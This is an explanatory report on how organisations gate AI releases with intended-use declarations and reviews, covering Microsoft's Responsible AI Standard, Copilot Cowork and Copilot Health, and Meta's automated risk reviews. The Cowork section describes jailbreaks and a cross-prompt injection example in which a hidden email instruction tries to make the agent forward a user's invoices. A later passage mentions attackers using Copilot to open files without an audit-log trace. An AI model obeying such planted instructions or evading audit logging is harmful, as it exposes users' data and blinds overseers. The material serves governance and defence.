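# Reviews and declarations of intended use before AI systems are released

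## How a release gate and a declaration of use work

Organisations that build or buy AI systems commonly review them before using them. The review usually involves a gate and a declaration. A gate is a point in the release process that a system may not pass until it meets a named condition or a named person approves it. The declaration, called a scenario attestation, is a signed or recorded statement in which the team or customer deploying the system says how they intend to use it. For example, a hospital supplier might state that its system drafts consultation notes for doctors to check, and that nobody will use it to choose a treatment. Reviewers then judge the system for the declared use, and their approval covers only that use.

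The practice has become more formal in recent years. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The studies from before 2023 mostly describe checks that individual advocates improvised, while several from 2024 and 2025 describe leading firms that require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment. Most of the studies are based on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence that such processes exist than that they prevent harm.

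"Scenario attestation" has no standard meaning, and organisations that want such a statement often call it something else, such as a statement of intended use or a use-case charter. Here it always means that a person or organisation vouches for a purpose. In computer security, attestation means that software or hardware produces a digitally signed statement about itself, for instance about which program ran on which inputs, and a verifier checks the signature. *KNOX* (2026) describes a design for running generative models under regulatory controls in which each step of a run produces a signed statement, and it specifies what a verifier may conclude from each one. Cryptographic attestation can establish which model ran in the hospital, but not that the doctors will check the notes.

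### Why the use has to be declared

The same language model can be used in a coding tool and in a hospital's records system. A colleague or an automatic test can catch a faulty function before the program runs, but the next doctor may rely on a clinical note that omits an allergy. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) compares twelve such settings, including coding and clinical documentation. They differ in how sensitive the data are, what the system has permission to do, who oversees it, and how severe, visible and reversible its failures are. Whether a test of the model alone carries over to a product depends on all these factors, and the product may add risks that no model test measured, such as unauthorised transactions. The argument draws on practitioners' experience rather than a systematic study, but its main point seems hard to dispute.

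The declared use also determines how much testing is enough. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for linking test results to release decisions, though nobody has yet validated it in practice. By its formula, if a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It takes 29 clean trials to put the rate below one in ten, 299 for one in a hundred and 2,995 for one in a thousand. Suppose a software team can accept one bad suggestion in ten, because programmers read every suggestion, while a hospital can accept no more than one bad note in a thousand. The hospital then needs about a hundred times as many trials of the same model, and they must resemble hospital work.

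Declaring a system's intended use narrows the testing problem but does not remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in real use, and that uses are so varied that it is very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure.

Organisations use the declaration and the gate together to catch:

- prohibited uses, which the law or the organisation's own policy rules out whatever the safeguards;
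- untested capabilities, as when testers examined a chatbot that could only write text and the team has since connected it to a payment system;
- missing safeguards, such as a refund limit that exists only in the model's instructions and that no server enforces;
- uses for which nobody has taken responsibility, where no named person would answer for a failure or has the job of watching for one.

### From declaration to decision

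The team or customer begins by writing down what the system is for. A template in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) has fields for the primary intended uses, the intended users, out-of-scope uses and a contact person. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for AI agents (systems that act through software tools), adds measurable success criteria, the people affected, an accountable owner, and limits on the actions, data and tools involved. Exclusions are especially useful because a reviewer can hold a team to "does not choose treatments" far more easily than to "supports clinicians". The declaration often comes from the developer's own product team, but customers can make one too. For example, customers of Microsoft's cloud service Azure declare what they will use certain AI services for.

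Few organisations could examine every release closely, so the next step is triage, which sorts proposed releases by risk to decide how much review each one gets. The sorting is usually based on answers to a questionnaire, such as Microsoft's triage questions. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU that may fall under its AI law, has categories ranging from potentially prohibited and potentially high-risk to lower-risk, plus one for uncertain cases, which go to a specialist. The weakness of triage is that the people who fill in the questionnaire want to release their product, and mild answers get them a shorter review. Srivastava's method closes one loophole by classifying a system on the harm it could do before counting its safeguards, so a team cannot get a lower category by promising a control.

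Teams whose systems need closer review then assemble evidence, which includes test results and usually an impact assessment, a document that records the system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the measures against them. Someone also has to decide in advance which findings are launch-blocking, meaning the team must resolve them before release, and which ones reviewers only note. In *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, the operator sets each check to "observe", "review" or "block". A failed "observe" check appears in the results but changes nothing. Certain critical failures, such as exposed personal data, block the release whatever the setting, and missing evidence never counts as a pass.

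That last rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the system. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, takes the same position on AI systems generally. But the agency thought requiring certification of every system before release was impractical, and it noted the objection that compulsory licensing would protect large established companies from new competitors.

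Reviewers compare the evidence with the declaration, and how far they should trust that evidence depends partly on who produced it. Srivastava distinguishes four sources: the team that built the system (self-assessment), a separate team under the same managers, an independent function inside the organisation, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. Where serious harm is possible, self-assessment alone is not enough, and the approver must be someone other than the evaluator and the business owner. Everyday practice seems less thorough. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues read mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe product deadlines that left time only for surface-level checks, and some fear that their processes are becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

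Reviewers may approve the release, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or grant a waiver, which is a recorded decision by an authorised person to let a system proceed without meeting a requirement. Any approval leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and a named person has to accept it. In Srivastava's scheme, that person sees either an upper estimate of the residual risk or a statement that nobody could estimate it. Every waiver needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date. Granting one does not change the verdict on the evidence, so an unproven claim remains unproven.

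A common condition is staged release, in which the developer opens a system to a small group first and to more people only after checking how it behaves. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed, as an option for developers of the most capable models, deploying in small-scale or reversible ways before large-scale or irreversible ones, so that they notice harm while it is still small. The standard example of an irreversible release is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Cutting the audience to 1% reduces how many people a known fault can reach but does not protect the people who still have access. For serious harms, Srivastava's rules therefore require a working control against the fault itself as well as a cap on the number of users.

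### Advisory and enforcing gates

All of these steps can take place without affecting the release. If the reviewers send their refusal by email and the product team controls the launch, the review is advisory, though it may still persuade people. A gate enforces a decision only when the release mechanism depends on that decision, so that the team cannot launch after a refusal.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on AI systems that write software, draws on earlier work on human oversight to set out four conditions for a person at a gate. The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence beforehand, decide without a forced default or an unmanageable queue, and come to the task intending and prepared to check the risk in question. Nobody has validated the list empirically, but it gives an auditor specific things to check. Jarmak also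 cites Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them.

Enforcement can also fail because parts of the system are missing. Jarmak built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for a person, then audited it and found that missing components let scripts bypass it. A second safeguard, meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, stopped blocking anything when one required program was absent, which engineers call failing open. Jarmak's remedy is to test the gate in a contained environment by disabling each part in turn, rejecting a release, and trying every route by which the release could still go ahead.

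A single setting can determine whether a rule blocks a release or only advises against it, so two companies with the same written rule could get different results. Google's cloud service Binary Authorization checks packaged software, known as container images, before it runs. According to Google Cloud's *key concepts* documentation, a rule can either block a package that breaks it or, in "dry run" mode, let the package through and log the violation. Google describes dry run as mainly a way to test a policy before switching it on. The service also always admits packages on an exemption list.

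### Signed approvals and fresh reviews

Binary Authorization also shows how a release system can use a signature to check that a package was approved. Each finished package has a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its contents that is unique for practical purposes. An approver signs the digest with a private key. At deployment, the service checks the signature with the matching public key and, in blocking mode, blocks any package without a valid one. If the team alters the package after approval, its digest changes and the old signature no longer matches.

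*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) extends the idea from the software to the declaration of use. In its design, every record of a passed check carries fingerprints of the exact files tested, the check's rules and the deployment context, including the intended use and risk tier. Records expire, and the gate holds the release unless every mandatory check has a valid one. A team therefore cannot reuse the coding tool's approval for the hospital or quietly relabel a high-risk system as low-risk.

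The two authors tested three gates against nine manipulations and faults. A gate that trusted the scheduling program to have run the right checks stopped one of the nine. A gate that verified signatures but not what they referred to stopped three, and the full design stopped eight. The authors devised the scenarios themselves, so the results show which checks stop these problems but are little evidence of how often anyone cheats.

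The ninth scenario passed every gate. Someone had changed how a fairness test grouped people, but the rules had never listed that definition among the test's inputs, so the old result still looked valid. To see how common such gaps are, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public data-processing projects. In 3.3% of the changes, the standard tool would have reused a result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the projects had the problem at least once. One of those projects was the system that the assessor of Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes. In January 2024 its staff changed a line in the script that measures how evenly the valuations treat different properties. The project did not list that script as an input until August, so until then the tool would have kept treating the earlier measurements as current.

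A more basic limit of signatures is that they show who vouched for a fact, not whether it is true. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) concedes this in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, which proposes that AI agents should need signed evidence from independent sources before any high-risk action, with refusal as the default. The paper also concedes that a declared intention may differ from the real one, so a false declaration passes if it is properly signed.

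Approvals can also become outdated. The UK government document suggests a new risk assessment when a developer trains a model further or gives it access to new tools. Repeating the whole review after every correction would be wasteful, so Srivastava proposes a sliding scale. Each piece of evidence lists the components on which it depends. A major change to a critical component voids the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a small patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. The scale does not capture how many small patches can add up to a different system, so Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated changes. A change of use is harder to notice than a change of software. If doctors start asking the note-writing system for treatment advice, the approval formally stands but no longer covers how the system is used. Every file and fingerprint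 stays the same, so somebody has to report the new use or find it by monitoring.

### An invented example

These invented figures show how errors at different steps combine. A company plans 1,000 launches in a year, of which 50 would cause serious harm. Based on its teams' declarations, 40 of those 50 go to expert reviewers, who stop 28. The other 22 go ahead, 10 because their teams misdescribed them and they never reached an expert, and 12 because the experts who examined them missed the problem.

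Triage found 80% of the harmful launches and the experts caught 70% of those they reviewed, so the whole process stopped 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The company would not know this figure, because it can count the 28 launches it stopped but learns of the 22 it missed only if someone discovers the harm and traces it back to the launch.

Better experts would help with the 12 but not with the 10 misdescribed launches. To find those, the company would have to check declarations that looked harmless. Suppose it sent 200 launches to experts, 160 of them harmless. The 10 would be among the other 800, and a random audit of 80 of those would contain one on average. That is a lot of reading to find one launch, but the audit would also give the company its only estimate of how often declarations are misleading.

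The example assumes a gate that can block launches. If the experts could only advise, and product teams overruled them on 7 of the 28, the number of harmful launches going out would rise from 22 to 29.

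## Microsoft's internal reviews before release

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases involving generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, for expert guidance before release, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The review requirements come from Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that dates from 2019. The figures and case studies are Microsoft's own, and they cover procedure in far more detail than results.

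### The 2022 rules

Microsoft's rulebook, the *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022), covered all of the company's AI systems. A team had to complete an impact assessment early, typically while defining what the product should do, and get its reviewers' approval before development began. The team then had to update the assessment and review it again at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

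An early review is useful because a team that has not yet built anything loses little by changing its plans. But reviewers at that point can only judge a plan, and the product may look quite different by launch. The repeat reviews gave them a chance to notice how the product had changed.

For each use it declared, the team had to explain how the system would solve the problem, choose measures of success, and give customers evidence that the system was fit for the purpose. If the evidence was missing or later contradicted the claim, the team had to fix the shortcoming, discontinue the system, or remove the use from its customer materials and warn existing customers. Teams therefore had a reason to declare few uses and describe them narrowly.

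Teams also had to set "Responsible Release Criteria", such as acceptable error rates. Missing one of these did not automatically stop a release. If a system failed its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team had to consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the problem until the team could fix it. For a Sensitive Use, the team also had to consult the Office of Responsible AI, which develops Microsoft's AI policy and runs its central reviews. Such a plan resembles a waiver, but the rule did not set the kind of expiry date Srivastava recommends.

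The fairness rules were similarly flexible. If a speech recogniser worked worse for one group than the team's own target allowed, the team had to reconsider the design. It could then record "justifiable factors", such as background noise, for any remaining difference. The wording did not require reviewers to hold products back, though they may well have used these consultations to do so.

### The re-engineered Standard

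Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on newer features, such as long-term memory, in 2024 and 2025. It has since rebuilt the whole Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and Microsoft checked the result against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. The Deployer Chapter, which had no equivalent before, covers applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and offers to its employees or to the public through its own products and websites. Microsoft may know little about how the developer built and tested such an application, so the chapter starts with the developer's documentation and then addresses what could go wrong in the setting where Microsoft plans to use it.

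Microsoft also divides the requirements into two types, according to *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), its post announcing the report. Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in specific cases. There is a core set for each of three layers: models, the platform services developers build on, and finished applications. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for further assessment.

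Suppose a team builds a simple chatbot that answers product questions. The core requirements for applications cover it. If the team then adds memory and open-ended personal conversation, the chatbot also comes under the new Sensitive Interactions Policy, one of the scenario sets. That policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. If the team lets the chatbot send emails, the requirements for agents apply as well.

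This arrangement deals directly with untested capabilities because each new capability has its own requirements. Microsoft can also revise the rules for agents without changing the other rules. But Microsoft's 2026 report describes the structure and not the individual requirements, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 timetable of annual and stage-by-stage reassessment still applies.

### One product's path to release

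A Microsoft team that had built the system from the hospital example, which drafts consultation notes for doctors to check, would begin by answering a small set of fact-based questions. Microsoft does not list the questions in the report, but asking for facts makes it harder for a team to give whatever answer it would like. For example, someone else can check whether a product's output goes into a patient's record more easily than whether the product is "high-risk".

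Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a survey the company sent its engineering teams before the EU's first bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025. Microsoft used it to check whether any existing system might fall under the bans. Experts read the responses and followed up with teams whose answers were unclear. The questions remain in the company's internal workflow tool for teams building new systems.

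Next, software uses the answers to assign a risk level and a list of requirements. A tool that suggests titles for slides might get a short list and the note-writing system a long one. Automating this step saves experts from sorting about ten cases every working day and helps teams with no specialist knowledge. But one wrong answer can produce the wrong list without any expert seeing it.

Microsoft has therefore added quality control, which is supposed to confirm that each assessment suits the product. The report does not explain what the checkers do, how many cases they examine or how often they change a risk level. The last figure would be particularly useful, for the same reason as the invented company's random audit.

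The team then gathers evidence, some of it from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure to an international reporting scheme, a product's developers generally red-team it themselves unless it is designated high-risk. Reviewers look at their work as part of a launch readiness assessment. High-risk products go to the AI Red Team, a central group independent of the product teams.

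The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if each covered a different release, that would be about one operation for every 25 generative AI cases in a year. Central teams also run automated tests, and Microsoft hires outside firms for some evaluations, but much of the red-team evidence that reviewers see must come from self-assessment.

The note-writing system would also go to central review as a Sensitive Use, because an error could injure a patient. Microsoft has released a similar feature, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiology report from the radiologist's findings. According to Microsoft, the reviewers' main concern was that a draft might contain statements with no basis in those findings. As a result of the review, the feature is off by default, and the radiologist must review and sign off each draft before it can enter a patient's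 record.

More than 100 radiologists first used Smart Impression on 40,000 reports in a private preview, and a public preview followed. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts as written and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a tired radiologist might accept a draft that leaves something out.

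Microsoft said in 2023 that its own safety review comes after one by its joint board with OpenAI, so products that use OpenAI's models may have already passed an earlier review.

### Sensitive and restricted uses

A product needs a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets priority for healthcare;
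- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as when cameras that analyse a public space discourage people from assembling there.

Because these criteria include "misuse", a team cannot avoid review by declaring a harmless purpose if a harmful one is easy to foresee. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the trigger as a simple way for both internal teams and customer-facing staff to flag cases that need more scrutiny. Customer-facing staff are often the first to hear what a customer really wants to do with a system.

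The reviewers include engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and they can call on a panel with further expertise in fields such as human rights. Their review produces requirements for that product, which often go beyond the general ones in the Standard.

Restricted uses are a separate category, which the Office of Responsible AI defines and updates. Under the 2022 Standard, a team with a restricted use had to record it and follow any requirements that applied. Microsoft's 2025 disclosure still referred to "specific restrictions", typically on development or deployment. The new Deployer Chapter is stricter and prohibits Microsoft from going ahead with any deployment in a restricted category.

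If Microsoft wanted to buy a system that ranks job applicants, it would count as a Sensitive Use because it would affect applicants' life opportunities. Reviewers might approve it with conditions, such as a human check on every rejection. If the system instead gave people a social score, which the EU bans, no conditions should be enough for approval, because Microsoft created new restricted uses to match the EU's prohibitions.

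Microsoft also has a milder category called unsupported uses, which a team can foresee but did not design or test the product for, or which it advises customers to avoid. Microsoft restricts customers partly through separate arrangements, including Limited Access, under which buyers of certain Azure services declare their intended uses.

### What Microsoft counts

Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them (more than 450) between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft counted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, and its latest figure is nearly 2,500, about 90% higher.

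The totals do not show how much of the growth came from more products, wider criteria or teams following the rules better. Many of the 2024 cases came from teams moving an existing product to a newer model or adding languages, rather than releasing a new one. We also don't know how many products appear in both totals, so we cannot add the totals together.

Microsoft gives the share of cases involving agents as a percentage of two different totals. In its summary of the year, 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases relate to agents, which would be about 750. In its overview of trends and its detailed account of the reviews, the figure is "more than 30%" of the 450 or so Sensitive Use cases, or at least 135. Both could be true, but the second reading is safer because it appears twice and the detailed account lists what the category includes: agents, systems that operate a computer, and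 autonomy in productivity software.

The shares below follow that reading. The last column converts Microsoft's percentages into approximate numbers.

| Type of case | Published share | Share of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and similar systems | More than 30% | Sensitive Use cases | At least 135 |
| Custom systems for customers | Nearly 30% | Sensitive Use cases | 130 |
| Custom systems in healthcare and life sciences | Nearly 21% | Custom systems | 28 |
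| Custom systems in financial services | 10% | Custom systems | 13 |

The share of custom systems is large for a company known mainly for selling the same software to many customers. Custom systems suit this kind of review because reviewers can ask about one customer, one purpose and one group of affected people. A general-purpose agent is much harder to review this way.

### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is such an agent within Microsoft 365, the company's office software, and runs on models from the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out by sending emails, scheduling meetings, creating documents or posting messages.

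Office work does not obviously meet any of the three Sensitive Use criteria, and Microsoft says only that Cowork qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities". Microsoft's *Application card*, the published declaration of what Cowork is for, tells customers to avoid uses that could cause significant injury or affect a person's legal status or access to credit, employment, housing or healthcare. These exclusions are essentially the first two criteria. The card also excludes work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings and medical decisions.

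Some exclusions are built into the software. For instance, Cowork refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Other exclusions seem to depend largely on the customer reading the card and complying with it.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified several main risks. A user might use prompts to get around Cowork's safeguards (a jailbreak). Cowork might produce harmful content or carry out a task inaccurately. An outsider might hide instructions in material Cowork reads (cross-prompt injection). For example, a supplier's email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's last ten invoices to an unfamiliar address. If the user asks for a summary of the email, Cowork might mistake the hidden text for part of its instructions.

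The product team tested Cowork's resistance to both kinds of attack, its tendency to produce harmful content, and its ability to stick to a task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no scores or baseline. The card lists further tests, such as whether an attacker could make Cowork email the wrong people or act without approval, also without results. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the problem remained when the reviewers approved the product.

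Three safeguards in Cowork are relevant to the stolen invoices. First, Cowork can reach only what the user can already reach. This protects colleagues' files but not the invoices, which belong to the user. Second, Cowork handles outside material cautiously and warns the user about possible injections, which helps if it detects the attack. Third, Cowork has an approval step, which Microsoft calls its "primary safety mechanism". Cowork pauses before a sensitive action and shows a preview, so the user would see the strange address and could cancel.

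But a user can turn off the approval step for similar actions by choosing "Don't ask again", which lasts only until the conversation ends. Someone who chooses this after approving three routine emails might not see a preview of a fourth that contains invoices. The card states that no irreversible action happens without "explicit human consent", which is true only if choosing that option counts as consent to emails that haven't been written yet.

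Microsoft words the rule a little differently in the transparency report, where it requires approval for every action that sends or modifies content unless the user already gave permission in the initial instructions. Under that wording, "summarise this and send it to the team" might count as permission. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, and Microsoft does not explain in the card what happens when a scheduled task reaches a sensitive action while the user is away.

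The approval step meets two of Jarmak's conditions for a person at a gate, since the user can see what the action involves and can stop it. It does not ensure that the user still checks carefully after many previews.

Microsoft opened Cowork to customers in its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. According to the company, this limited exposure while the team gathered feedback and checked that the safeguards worked. Staging the release this way was sensible, but the trial would be easier to assess if Microsoft had reported how many people took part, what went wrong and what result would have postponed the June launch.

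The product can also change after release. Users can write up to 50 custom skills, which are instructions that teach Cowork new tasks, and can add plugins from other companies. Microsoft warns that it does not validate custom skills. An office's version of Cowork may therefore do things no reviewer considered, and in the card Microsoft leaves it to the customer to check them.

### Copilot Health

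Copilot Health is a consumer product that answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices. It also had a Sensitive Use review. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks: answers without a credible medical source and answers based on too little information about the user.

Microsoft illustrates the second risk with a user who asks about calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight. The flight raises the possibility of a blood clot, so general advice about sore muscles could be accurate and still be dangerous for this person. Copilot Health therefore asks follow-up questions if the user agrees. To address the first risk, the team used a published framework for judging the credibility of health sources and added answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments.

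More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated Copilot Health, as did members of the public. Microsoft does not give their results. In May 2026 it released the product to selected users in the United States aged 18 or over, to match the participants in its pre-release research. This limit is more specific than Cowork's because it keeps the first users close to the group for which the team had some evidence.

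### Enforcement across the company

Microsoft has several levels of oversight to apply these rules across thousands of engineers. At the top, the Responsible AI Council meets every quarter under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, and each is accountable for how their own group follows the rules. Below them, division leads run the process, and specialists called responsible AI champions work inside product groups and help teams prepare for review. A committee of the board of directors also receives regular reports.

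This arrangement usefully makes a senior person in each group answer for compliance, but the same person may also have to answer for shipping products on time. Central Sensitive Use reviews partly provide the separate approver that Srivastava recommends, but Microsoft does not explain who decides when the reviewers and a vice president disagree.

In 2024 Microsoft introduced a workflow tool that brings the Standard's requirements together. It later added a dashboard that shows which teams use the tool and which requirements they have completed, so a manager can spot a missing review. This is weaker than a release system that can block a launch, such as Google's Binary Authorization, and the 2026 report does not describe a company-wide block of that kind. However, in one example from the report, the teams behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on the company's websites, run automated safety and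 accuracy tests and halt deployment if the results fall short.

Under the Deployer Chapter, teams must also record each application's intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal AI asset registry. Each entry serves as a permanent scenario attestation. If a department buys a system to summarise meetings and later uses it to assess employees, an auditor can spot the change, but only by checking the entry against actual practice.

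Training is the broadest measure. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed its latest business conduct course, which includes responsible AI, and that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the risks of AI agents. These figures measure attendance, and it is hard to know how much the training changes what people do when a deadline is close.

Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy and process to cover concerns about AI, and its 2025 disclosure mentions an anonymous channel. This could matter if a team gives false answers to the routing questions, because its records will look in order and its own engineers are the people most likely to know the answers are false.

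### Refusals and delays

At a Stanford University conference in 2019, Brad Smith described two sales of facial recognition that Microsoft had turned down over human rights concerns. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) reports that one potential customer wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and people from minorities for questioning disproportionately often, because the system had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. The other deal would have put facial recognition on cameras across a capital city.

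Those decisions concerned customers, but in 2023 Microsoft said that it had also declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. If it finds a risk in one of its most capable models that it cannot sufficiently reduce, such as serious help with building a biological weapon, Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment until it can.

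Microsoft's 2026 report does not give the number of releases that reviewers refused or delayed, and neither does the chapter on release decisions in the 2025 report. Without that number, readers can't infer much from the review totals about how strict the reviews are. Microsoft would publish the same total of 450 Sensitive Use cases whether reviewers asked for small changes and approved them all, or refused 50 and delayed another 100.

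A count of refusals could also be misleading. An effective review might refuse very few cases, because teams that expect it to be strict may drop their worst ideas before submitting them. It would help to know how many cases teams withdrew, how many went ahead only with conditions, and how many went ahead despite an unmet requirement.

The case studies cannot fill the gap, because every product in the two reports' chapters on release was released. They do show that testing can lead to changes before release, even changes with drawbacks. Microsoft's tests of its image generator MAI-Image-1 found that the model sometimes drew children when the user had not asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures.

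Another way to judge the reviews is to look at problems that emerge after release. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. After outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log customers rely on, Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the fault. But it does not publish how such cases relate to the earlier reviews, so we cannot tell how many of the 600 involved products that the routing questions had classed as low-risk, and how many involved products that experts had examined and approved.

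## Meta's automation of product risk reviews

Each month, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices before release, according to its *Privacy progress update*. For years people did almost all of this work. In 2025 Meta began moving most of it to software and asked product teams to confirm themselves that they had met the software's requirements. Microsoft also uses software to assign requirements based on a team's answers, but under Meta's plan no human reviewer would look at most projects afterwards.

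### What the Federal Trade Commission requires

The law requires some of these reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put Facebook under a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 the government accused the company of violating it, for instance by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data. The company settled for $5 billion and accepted a stricter order.

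Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta must conduct a privacy review before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice. The review covers the risks to users' data, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must also record the outcome, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

If the risk is material, as with a product for minors or one that uses health data, Meta has to write a fuller report. The report must list any known safeguards that Meta chose not to use, such as collecting less data, and give the reason for each.

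Every quarter these reports go to the chief executive and to an independent assessor, who evaluates the whole privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Mark Zuckerberg must also certify that the company is complying, and the FTC notes in a fact sheet that this exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

The clause on privacy reviews does not require a person to make the decision, so automating that decision does not obviously break the order. The clause also covers only personal data. It would apply to a chatbot that stores a child's messages, but it largely does not address whether the chatbot's replies are suitable for a child.

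The order is stricter about declarations from outsiders. Companies that build apps on Meta's platform must certify each year what they use each type of user data for, which is a scenario attestation. Meta must cut off their access to any data whose use they don't certify, and it must check on them with automated scans, manual reviews and audits. The assessor may not rely primarily on the assertions of Meta's management. The order is less specific about how far Meta can rely on what its own product teams say, though Meta must test its safeguards at least once a year.

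### The 2025 plan

Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve an update before a team could send it to Meta's billions of users. The assessors asked, for example, whether a change could violate privacy, harm minors or help misleading content spread. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published in May by the US broadcaster NPR, reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, one of whom said the rollout had been growing through April and May.

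In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", which identifies the risks and sets requirements. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements.

Suppose an Instagram team wants to let people share their location with friends. The system might require the feature to be off by default and to delete old locations after a set period. The team would build both safeguards, confirm that they were in place and launch.

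People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those on which the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and Allyn and Bond report that the product teams decide whether to ask for it. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that a case also goes to a person if the automated review flags an issue or if the case involves an area the automation does not cover.

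Sherman objected to NPR's account and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said staff write down in advance the decisions that need no "nuanced discussion", such as rules for deleting data, and a system then applies them. But he also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so his account differs less from NPR's than his objection suggests. People write the rules and software determines which ones apply to a project, so people still control the standards even if nobody looks at the individual case.

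Meta may also have weakened the reviewers' power to stop a launch. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a February 2025 report by the news site The Information that privacy teams might lose authority over decisions to delay products. If that happened, even a human review could be only advisory. The European Union is partly exempt from the changes. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters will still make decisions about products and user data there.

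### The argument over self-certification

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". Several people who had worked there were unconvinced. A former executive expected Meta to launch more products faster, with less scrutiny, and so to prevent fewer problems before they caused harm. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" because reviewers provided a human view of how things could go wrong.

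Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. He added that Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch, and that privacy is not the main basis for evaluating their staff. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta now describes privacy as a core component of performance evaluation for its engineering teams, which would help, but it doesn't explain how much weight privacy gets relative to speed.

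There is also a reasonable case for automation. Meta handles 1,800 reviews a month, or more than 80 every working day, and many of them must concern small changes. Software can consistently apply a deletion rule that a busy reviewer might forget. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, though she thought people should check it. Krieger also saw room for some automation but worried about Meta pushing it too far.

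Meta's reply is weak because it relies on the term "low-risk", a label that depends heavily on what the team has written. NPR's documents also show that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and "integrity", its term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Sherman confirmed that youth protection would be among the first areas. A wrong classification in these areas could be serious, although a change to a teenager's account can be trivial.

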